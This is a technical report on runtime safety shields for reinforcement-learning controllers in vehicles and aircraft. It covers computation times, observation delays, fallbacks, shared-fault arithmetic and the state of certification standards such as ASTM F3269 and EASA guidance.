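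A horizon of 15 steps was enough to prevent every collision during one training experiment. A shorter horizon can miss danger just beyond it, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend looking farther ahead than the longest distance between neighbouring decision points. They also warn that the method is unlikely to work if every state requires a decision. The program would then have almost no time between decisions, and the number of possible futures would grow very rapidly. Driving and flying are close to this case, since the controller issues a new command in every cycle.

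#### A longer look ahead for better routes

Looking ahead can also help a vehicle reach its destination. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) tests this with Dyna-Q, an RL algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings and trains in it. The method assumes the vehicle already has a safe fallback. If the shield predicts that the controller's plan would become unsafe within the next few steps, it simulates alternatives, taking its own future corrections into account, and picks the action with the highest predicted reward.

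In one test, a controller trained on a small grid had its usual route blocked. With a simple shield that stopped it whenever it chose an unsafe move, the controller stayed safe but never reached its goal. With a prediction horizon of zero, it got stuck in a loop. With a horizon of one, it found a way round that was on average 6% longer than the best route, and a horizon of two reduced this to 5%.

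The average time per step rose from 1.15 seconds with a horizon of one to 1.76 seconds with a horizon of two, although the grids had at most 49 cells. Much of this time may be unrelated to the shield, because a retrained controller without one took 0.72 seconds. The obstacles in these tests did not roam, but Jin and colleagues calculate that an obstacle free to move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells by the third step, more than half of their grid.

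#### Comparison with control cycles

A train's control cycle is usually 0.2 seconds. Designs for cars and aircraft vary, but 0.1 seconds is a typical interval for planning a car's movements, and an aircraft's flight controls often need a new command at least every 0.02 seconds. The table shows how many cycles would pass during each calculation.

| Calculation | Time | Train cycles | Car cycles | Aircraft cycles |
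|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction on the model racing car, average | 0.14 s | 0.7 | 1.4 | 7 |
| Online shield for Snake, 17 steps ahead, slowest of 200 | under 1 s | up to 5 | up to 10 | up to 50 |
| Predictive shield for Dyna-Q, two steps ahead, average | 1.76 s | 9 | 18 | 88 |
| Online shield for Snake, 20 steps ahead, slowest of 200 | about 3 s | 15 | 30 | 150 |

SSA-DRL's search for a replacement command would fit within a train's control cycle, since most of its calculations took less than 0.02 seconds. The other methods in the table would need faster computers, better software or simpler models to control a car or aircraft directly. These methods could already help with slower decisions, such as which taxiway an aircraft should take at the next junction, because an aircraft on the ground can wait for the answer.

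Average running times are little help in judging whether a shield will always finish in time. Even the slowest of 200 measurements is not an upper limit, because a car that decides ten times a second makes 200 decisions every 20 seconds, and a later one could take longer. Evaluating a formula or looking up a value in a table takes nearly the same few operations every time, so engineers can work out the longest running time in advance. A search through possible futures takes longer when more vehicles are nearby, which is also when the shield is most needed.

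### When observations arrive late

A fast check can still be wrong if its information is out of date. Sensors, data links and object-recognition software all take time, so the shield may be using a pedestrian's position from half a second ago. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues calculate shields that remain safe up to a fixed maximum delay.

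Suppose that observations arrive three steps late. The shield knows the state from three steps ago and the three commands sent since then. It does not know what other road users have done in the meantime, so it allows an action only if the action is safe whatever they did. The program builds such a shield in stages:

1. It calculates the safe actions for every state as if there were no delay.
2. For a delay of one step, it takes each observed state together with the command already sent, and lists every state that could follow. It allows an action only if the action is safe in all of them.
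3. It repeats this for a delay of two steps, using the result for one step, and continues up to the maximum delay.

After each stage, the program discards the states that have no safe strategy. It can do so because a state that is unsafe with a short delay is also unsafe with a longer one.

Delayed information can add tens of metres to the gap that the following-distance rule requires. In the earlier example, both cars travelled at 30 m/s and the rear car needed a gap of 79 metres with a response time of 0.5 seconds. If its information arrives half a second late, it responds half a second later and needs 103 metres. Delays of 1 and 1.5 seconds increase the gap to 127 and 152 metres. States with smaller gaps are then no longer in the safe set, even though the brakes and the driver ahead are the same.

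These figures assume that the rear car accelerates until it responds. If the shield stores the commands already sent, and those commands only held the speed constant, 116 metres is enough for the longest delay instead of 152. Storing commands takes memory, because with three possible commands and a delay of three steps, each observed state has 27 possible histories. Cano Córdoba therefore also describes shields that store fewer commands. These use less memory but are more conservative, because they have to allow for any command that might have been sent in the steps they don't store.

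#### Tests in a grid world

Cano Córdoba and colleagues first tested their shields on a robot that collected treasure while a child chased it. The shield had to prevent collisions with the child. The table shows averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps each. The shield used in these games replaced unsafe actions with ones that kept the robot as many steps as possible from a collision.

| Delay in steps | Treasures collected | Interventions |
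|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

With a delay of three steps, the robot collected over a third less treasure, because the shield kept it farther from the child's last known position. Cano Córdoba and colleagues also tried choosing replacement actions that led to states able to tolerate the longest delay. This reduced interventions from 107.5 to 95.9 at a delay of one step, but made almost no difference at three. This method also takes more computation, because the program has to solve the problem for several delays even if the vehicle has only a short one.

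#### Tests in CARLA

They then tested the shields in CARLA, after making its default driver more reckless. In one scenario, two cars approached a crossing without traffic lights, and the shield received the other car's position and speed up to three half-second steps late. The shield had to prevent a collision however the other car accelerated or braked.

The model recorded each car's distance from the crossing in steps of 2 metres, up to 100 metres, and its speed in steps of 1 m/s, up to 20 m/s, which gives about 1.1 million states. Cano Córdoba and colleagues assumed braking at only 2 m/s², so a car at top speed would need the entire 100 metres to stop. They made the model cautious to cover the differences between the grid and the simulator's continuous movement.

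The shields prevented collisions in all the critical situations tested. With longer delays, the car braked earlier and the shield was active for longer. The shield also switched on and off several times during one approach, because it responded to possible dangerous behaviour by the other car that often did not occur. Some of this caution may come from how the model defines a collision. The published formula counts a collision whenever both cars are equally far from the crossing, even if each is still 50 metres away.

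In a second scenario, the car approached a pedestrian crossing. In the model, a pedestrian could move 1 metre in any direction per step, so after a three-step delay the pedestrian could be 3 metres from the last observed position. The shield again braked earlier as the delay grew. Rounding errors occasionally took the car into states where the shield had no safe action available. No safety violation followed, but the proof does not cover those states.

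Calculating the shields on a computer with an AMD Ryzen 9 5900 processor took the following times.

| Delay | Crossing with another car | Pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 13 s | 9 s |
| 1 s | 48 s | 34 s |
| 1.5 s | 167 s | 119 s |

Each extra step of delay multiplies the calculation time by about 3.5, slightly more than the number of commands available to the car. The times are short because each step lasts 0.5 seconds, so a delay of 1.5 seconds is only 3 steps. With a control cycle of 0.1 seconds, the same delay would be 15 steps. If the trend continued, the calculation for two cars would then take about 18 years, even without the finer grid that such short steps would require. A delay of 0.3 seconds would still be only 3 steps, so the method suits systems whose delay is a few control cycles at most.

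### When the check misses its deadline

Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that their online shield has no guaranteed maximum computing time. They recommend it only where the vehicle can do something harmless, such as wait, until the shield's answer arrives. For a moving vehicle, the system should treat a late answer as a rejection and carry out the fallback.

Repeating the previous command is not a safe substitute for braking when a check is late. Suppose the train is travelling at 20 m/s with 210 metres left. The shield correctly lets it accelerate for one 0.2-second cycle, because it could still stop afterwards with 2 metres to spare. If the next check is late, the train stops in time if it brakes immediately, but passes the stopping point at 3.5 m/s if it accelerates for another cycle before braking. To tolerate one late check without braking, the shield would have to assume a 0.4-second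 cycle from the start, which would require about 8 more metres of track.

Letting the controller's command through unchecked is even riskier, particularly if the controller trained with a shield. In one Snake experiment, two controllers each played 1,000 games without a shield. The one trained without a shield won 870, while the one trained with a shield won only 698. When they played with the shield on, they won 913 and 906 games, respectively.

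A car or aircraft needs a fallback that is ready before the deadline, because planning a new escape could also take too long. Some of the earlier designs attach a fail-safe manoeuvre to every approved command, and the shield can store this manoeuvre as the fallback. If the next check is late, the car follows its stored path to a safe stop, or the aeroplane begins its stored turn. The controller can resume once a later check succeeds. A timer that runs independently of the shield's computer should start the fallback, since a frozen program cannot signal that it is late.

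Even a safe fallback is a nuisance if it happens often. If a train runs a check every 0.2 seconds and 1% of the checks are late, it will brake unexpectedly three times a minute on average. An engineer could avoid most of these stops and slowdowns by running a simple formula alongside the slower shield. When the shield's check is late, the vehicle can still carry out a command that is clearly safe according to the formula, and it needs its fallback only when the command fails that test.

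## Would regulators accept a shield as proof of safety?

Railway authorities already accept a similar argument. Because automatic train protection can stop the train, the system that drives it doesn't have to meet the same safety standard. Aviation has a published standard for building aircraft systems this way, but there is no public example of a civil regulator approving an RL controller because it had a shield. Most of the aviation rules that would cover RL are still drafts.

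### The argument for certifying the shield

As with Collins's taxiing network, regulators can learn little about an RL controller from the usual evidence of how engineers designed and tested the software. Testing alone is not a practical substitute, because verifying an autonomous controller by traditional means may take hundreds of billions of hours of tests, according to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*.

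A shield reduces what the manufacturer has to prove. If it stops every harmful action, nobody has to prove that the controller never requests one. The shield is much simpler than the controller, and engineers can verify it with established methods. As Cofer argues, the learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the design prevents this from affecting safety.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) describes a design based on this argument. It is mainly for drones but may also suit crewed aircraft. Trusted components surround an untrusted "complex function", which can be an AI program. These components check incoming data, monitor the aircraft, switch control and carry out the fallback. The more harm the untrusted function could do, the more rigorously engineers must develop the trusted components.

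Aviation grades this rigour from level A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to level E. Under ARP4754A, the general standard for developing aircraft systems, if two independent components guard against the same catastrophe and one reaches level A, the other can be as low as level C. A manufacturer could therefore develop the shield to level A and the learned controller to level C.

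The design should also make the controller easier to improve. ASTM expects manufacturers to be able to update the untrusted function after certification with few changes to the approval. For RL, this would mean installing a retrained network without changing the certified shield.

### What the shield needs besides a proof

The shield has to work wherever the aircraft flies. Under F3269, engineers calculate the protected conditions as

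*D*<sub>RTA</sub> = *D*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *D*<sub>RF</sub>,

where *D*<sub>M</sub> contains all conditions in which at least one monitor reliably detects trouble, and *D*<sub>RF</sub> all those in which at least one fallback reliably keeps the aircraft safe. If a drone's monitor works in winds of up to 15 m/s but its emergency landing only in winds of up to 10 m/s, the drone may not fly in winds above 10 m/s.

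This overlap doesn't ensure that the fallback suits the danger. A drone might be in conditions where its monitor can detect a low battery and it can hover reliably, but hovering would drain the battery further. F3269 therefore also requires the monitor to select a suitable fallback. Engineers must still identify every relevant hazard, because a shield only prevents those in its specification. For example, the filter on the X-62A kept the jet within its altitude limits but did not control its speed.

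The shield must also act early enough. F3269 distinguishes between an outer limit that the aircraft must never cross and an inner threshold that triggers the fallback. The distance between them must leave enough room to detect the danger, switch control and carry out the fallback.

The fallback has to be trustworthy and ready when the monitor selects it. On NASA's test drone, described by Ancel and colleagues, a program checked whether the autopilot could carry out each fallback. It allowed the drone to hover only if its position and speed data were healthy, but allowed an immediate landing from any state. The landing still depended on the unverified commercial autopilot, so the design would not meet F3269's requirement for a trusted fallback.

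Under F3269, a switch of control must not jolt the aircraft, and exactly one function may supply the command at any time. These rules suit a post-shield that switches to a fallback. They fit the X-62A's filter less well, because it mixes two commands. They fit a pre-shield least, because the learned controller makes the final choice from a list of allowed actions, and a trusted program would still have to check that the chosen action was on the list. F3269 lets designers adapt the arrangement, so it does not necessarily rule out the filter or the pre-shield.

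Independence is the hardest requirement to meet. If the controller and the shield rely on the same sensor, one fault can mislead both. F3269 does not require separate sensors, but it has a trusted program check incoming data for impossible values and contradictions. If satellite navigation shows a drone moving 200 metres in a second while its other instruments show a speed of 20 m/s, the program can reject the position. But it may accept a plausible error, such as a position that drifts slowly or a camera image in which the software has missed a pedestrian.

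### How much a shared fault matters

Suppose that a controller would cause an accident once in 100 hours if nothing corrected it, and that the shield fails in one of every 10,000 cases where it is needed. If the shield fails independently of the controller, there are 0.01 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁶ accidents an hour. Now suppose that in 1% of the cases where the controller needs correction, the cause is a sensor fault that also keeps the shield from detecting the danger. These cases alone cause 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ accidents an hour, a hundred times as many.

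In general, the number of accidents per hour is

*r* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*],

where *r* is how often per hour the controller needs correction, *c* is the share of those cases in which the same fault blinds the shield, and *p* is the shield's failure rate in the rest.

For large aircraft, the usual target for each kind of catastrophic failure is no more than about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion hours. The failure rate of the shield in the example is 1,000 times this target without shared faults and 100,000 times with them. For the simplest small aeroplanes, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets a target of 10⁻⁶, which the shield would barely meet, and only without shared faults.

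| Controller needs correction | Share due to a fault that also blinds the shield | Shield's failure rate in the other cases | Accidents per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 hours | None | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Once in 100 hours | None | 1 in 10 million | 10⁻⁹ |
| Once in 100 hours | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Once in 100 hours | 1% | 1 in 10 million | 10⁻⁴ |
| Once in 1,000 hours | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ |

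With shared faults, making the shield a thousand times more reliable barely changes the accident rate. Better training barely changes it either, as the last row shows. In 10,000 hours, the original controller needs correction 100 times, once because of a shared fault. If training removes 90 of the other 99 cases, the shared fault still causes one accident. The only remedy is to make shared faults rarer, for example by giving the shield its own sensors. Meeting the target would require less than one shared fault in a billion hours.

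#### Showing that the numbers are right

Testing cannot easily confirm such low rates. To show with 95% confidence that a shield fails less than once in 10 million cases, engineers would need about 30 million cases without a failure. At one case every 100 hours, that would take 3 billion hours. Engineers can create dangerous situations much faster in a simulator, but a simulator only includes the shared faults they thought of. Even showing that shared faults account for less than 1% of real cases would take about 300 cases without one, or 30,000 hours.

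A mathematical proof replaces most of this testing for the shield's logic, but not for its sensors or computer. The manufacturer would also have to estimate how often the controller needs correction. Counting interventions would overestimate this, because a conservative shield also blocks harmless actions.

A learned controller can need correction far more often than once in 100 hours. In motorway experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, controllers trained with a shield collided in at least 23% of 12-second scenes when the shield was switched off, compared with about 1% for controllers trained without one. If all driving were like those scenes, the rates would be about 69 and 3 collisions an hour. With a shield that fails in one of 10,000 cases, a controller trained with a shield would have an accident about every 145 hours, and one trained without a shield about every 3,300 hours.

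F3269 accordingly advises designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poor controller. The same arithmetic limits how freely designers can install retrained networks. If the new network needs correction ten times as often as the old one, there will be about ten times as many accidents, even with the same shield. A regulator would therefore have reason to check each new network's correction rate.

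### What the rules require in late 2026

For aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is also developing guidance and rules for AI, and a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE is writing a standard for machine learning. EASA (2026) asked for comments by 12 August on the third issue of its main guidance, called a concept paper. The committee's standard has two names, ARP6983 and ED-324, and is outlined in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

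For cars, the main documents are UN regulations on automated driving and ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise even when no component has failed. EN 50129 covers railway signalling.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Monitor around an untrusted controller | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | Published, voluntary | Main subject | Included as a form of AI |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Not the focus, which is how to develop the learned component | Left to a later issue |
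| EASA concept paper, third issue | Draft guidance | Independent oversight system for some highly automated uses | Included |
| UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping | In force | Fallback manoeuvre required, but no separate shield | Not singled out |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems in general | Scheduled for adoption in 2026 | Design left to the manufacturer | Not singled out |
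| ISO 21448 | Published, voluntary | One possible safety measure | Not singled out |
| EN 50129 | In use for approving signalling | Safety levels for protection systems | Not singled out |

#### Aircraft

ASTM has published F3269, but a manufacturer can rely on it only if the regulator accepts it as a way of complying with the rules. The FAA has accepted another ASTM standard, F3264-25, which covers small aeroplanes. AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* reports that manufacturers may use it to comply with 65 sections of the regulations, or propose another method. The FAA has at least taken an interest in F3269, as one of its employees co-wrote Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues' explanation of the thinking behind the standard's revision.

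The first issue of ARP6983 does not cover RL, which is left to the second. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers, and only if the learning ends before the system enters service. The standard also goes no higher than level C.

The first issue of the standard is also late. In August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists a target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on what the standard would need for RL is due on 30 June 2027.

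The level C limit may be less of an obstacle for a shielded controller, because ARP4754A would allow level C for the controller if the shield were independent and reached level A. If the second issue keeps the same limit, it could still cover a shielded learned controller.

F3269 allows run-time assurance to replace the usual evidence about how engineers developed the untrusted function, but EASA wants evidence about the learned component as well. Its framework also includes measures for the risk that remains, because, as EASA acknowledged in 2021, it may not always be possible to open the "AI black box" far enough. In Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, EASA's Soudain explains that these measures are for cases in which developers can't fully show that a system has learned correctly or explain its behaviour. A shield would fit among these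 measures, but as an addition to the other evidence.

Researchers are working on ways to provide that other evidence for RL. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for building safety arguments about machine learning. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without colliding with anything.

EASA's rules are further behind than its guidance. EASA classifies AI by how much people are involved. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may act with little or no human intervention during the operation. An RL controller flying an aircraft alone would be at Level 3. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that the first proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2, and leaves RL for later. *EASA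 Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 EASA was still working towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

The third issue of the concept paper does cover RL and Level 3, though it is not binding. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial blog summary, describes an independent "operational oversight system" that would replace a human supervisor. This is close to a shield, but the summary gives no technical requirements. The draft would also allow a system that makes flying safer overall to meet a standard one level lower, except where a failure would be catastrophic. A shielded controller that could crash an aircraft would therefore probably not qualify for the lower standard.

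EASA already applies its earlier concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular project. That work concerns AI that supports people such as pilots and air traffic controllers. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* also describes AI as supporting many operations in the industry but not yet flying the aeroplane. Learned controllers flew the X-62A in military experiments with a safety pilot aboard, not under approval for regular service.

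#### Cars

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, applies to cars that keep their lane automatically. If the driver doesn't take over when asked, the car must carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop. The regulation does not require a separate program, proved correct, to trigger this fallback.

The planned general regulation on automated driving requires a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. It also involves audits, tests and monitoring of cars in service. A manufacturer could include a shield's proof in the safety case, but would also have to justify the shield's assumptions about sensors and other road users.

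ISO 21448 addresses many of these assumptions. It covers cases where every component works as designed but the car is still dangerous, for example because its camera software doesn't recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing. The manufacturer has to look for conditions that cause such errors and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

#### Trains

EN 50129 requires a safety case for signalling equipment. At the standard's highest safety level, which automatic train protection typically has to reach, a safety function must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour).

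An RL controller could be easier to approve on a train than in a car or aircraft, because trains already have certified automatic protection. A shield inside the driving system, as in SSA-DRL, would then not need the highest safety integrity level. The railway would still have to show that automatic train protection covers every hazard the new controller could create. For example, preventing excessive speed would not stop a controller that operates the doors from opening them on the wrong side.

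### Could the shield itself cause accidents?

A shield that intervenes needlessly can cause an accident that the controller would have avoided. If a car brakes hard for no reason, the driver behind may hit it. A sudden pull-up can injure aircraft passengers who aren't wearing seat belts, and a drone that lands unnecessarily may come down near people.

Suppose a shield brakes needlessly once an hour and one in 10,000 of these interventions causes a crash. This adds 10⁻⁴ crashes an hour. The controller in the earlier example would crash 10⁻² times an hour without a shield, so the shield still makes it about 100 times safer. But a controller that needs correction only once in 100,000 hours would crash 10⁻⁵ times an hour without the shield, and about ten times as often with it. The objection therefore becomes stronger as controllers improve.

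One reply is that a shield with a good enough model would not choose a dangerous fallback when a safer one was available. For example, if the model includes the car behind, the shield can brake earlier or more gently. That is fair for hazards in the model, but a proof based on RSS does not cover being hit from behind.

Engineers can also make needless interventions rarer by having the system intervene later. The ground-collision system that ASTM uses as an example leaves the pilot in control until impact is imminent. Intervening late leaves less room for errors in the model, however. Engineers can also use a latched design, in which the fallback keeps control until the aircraft meets set conditions. This stops control from switching rapidly back and forth, but each intervention lasts longer.

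Regulators would have to judge a shield by both the accidents it fails to prevent and those it causes. F3269 requires detection of unsafe behaviour but only recommends that designers set an acceptable false-alarm rate and avoid frequent switching. For a car in dense traffic, there is a good case for requiring a false-alarm limit too.
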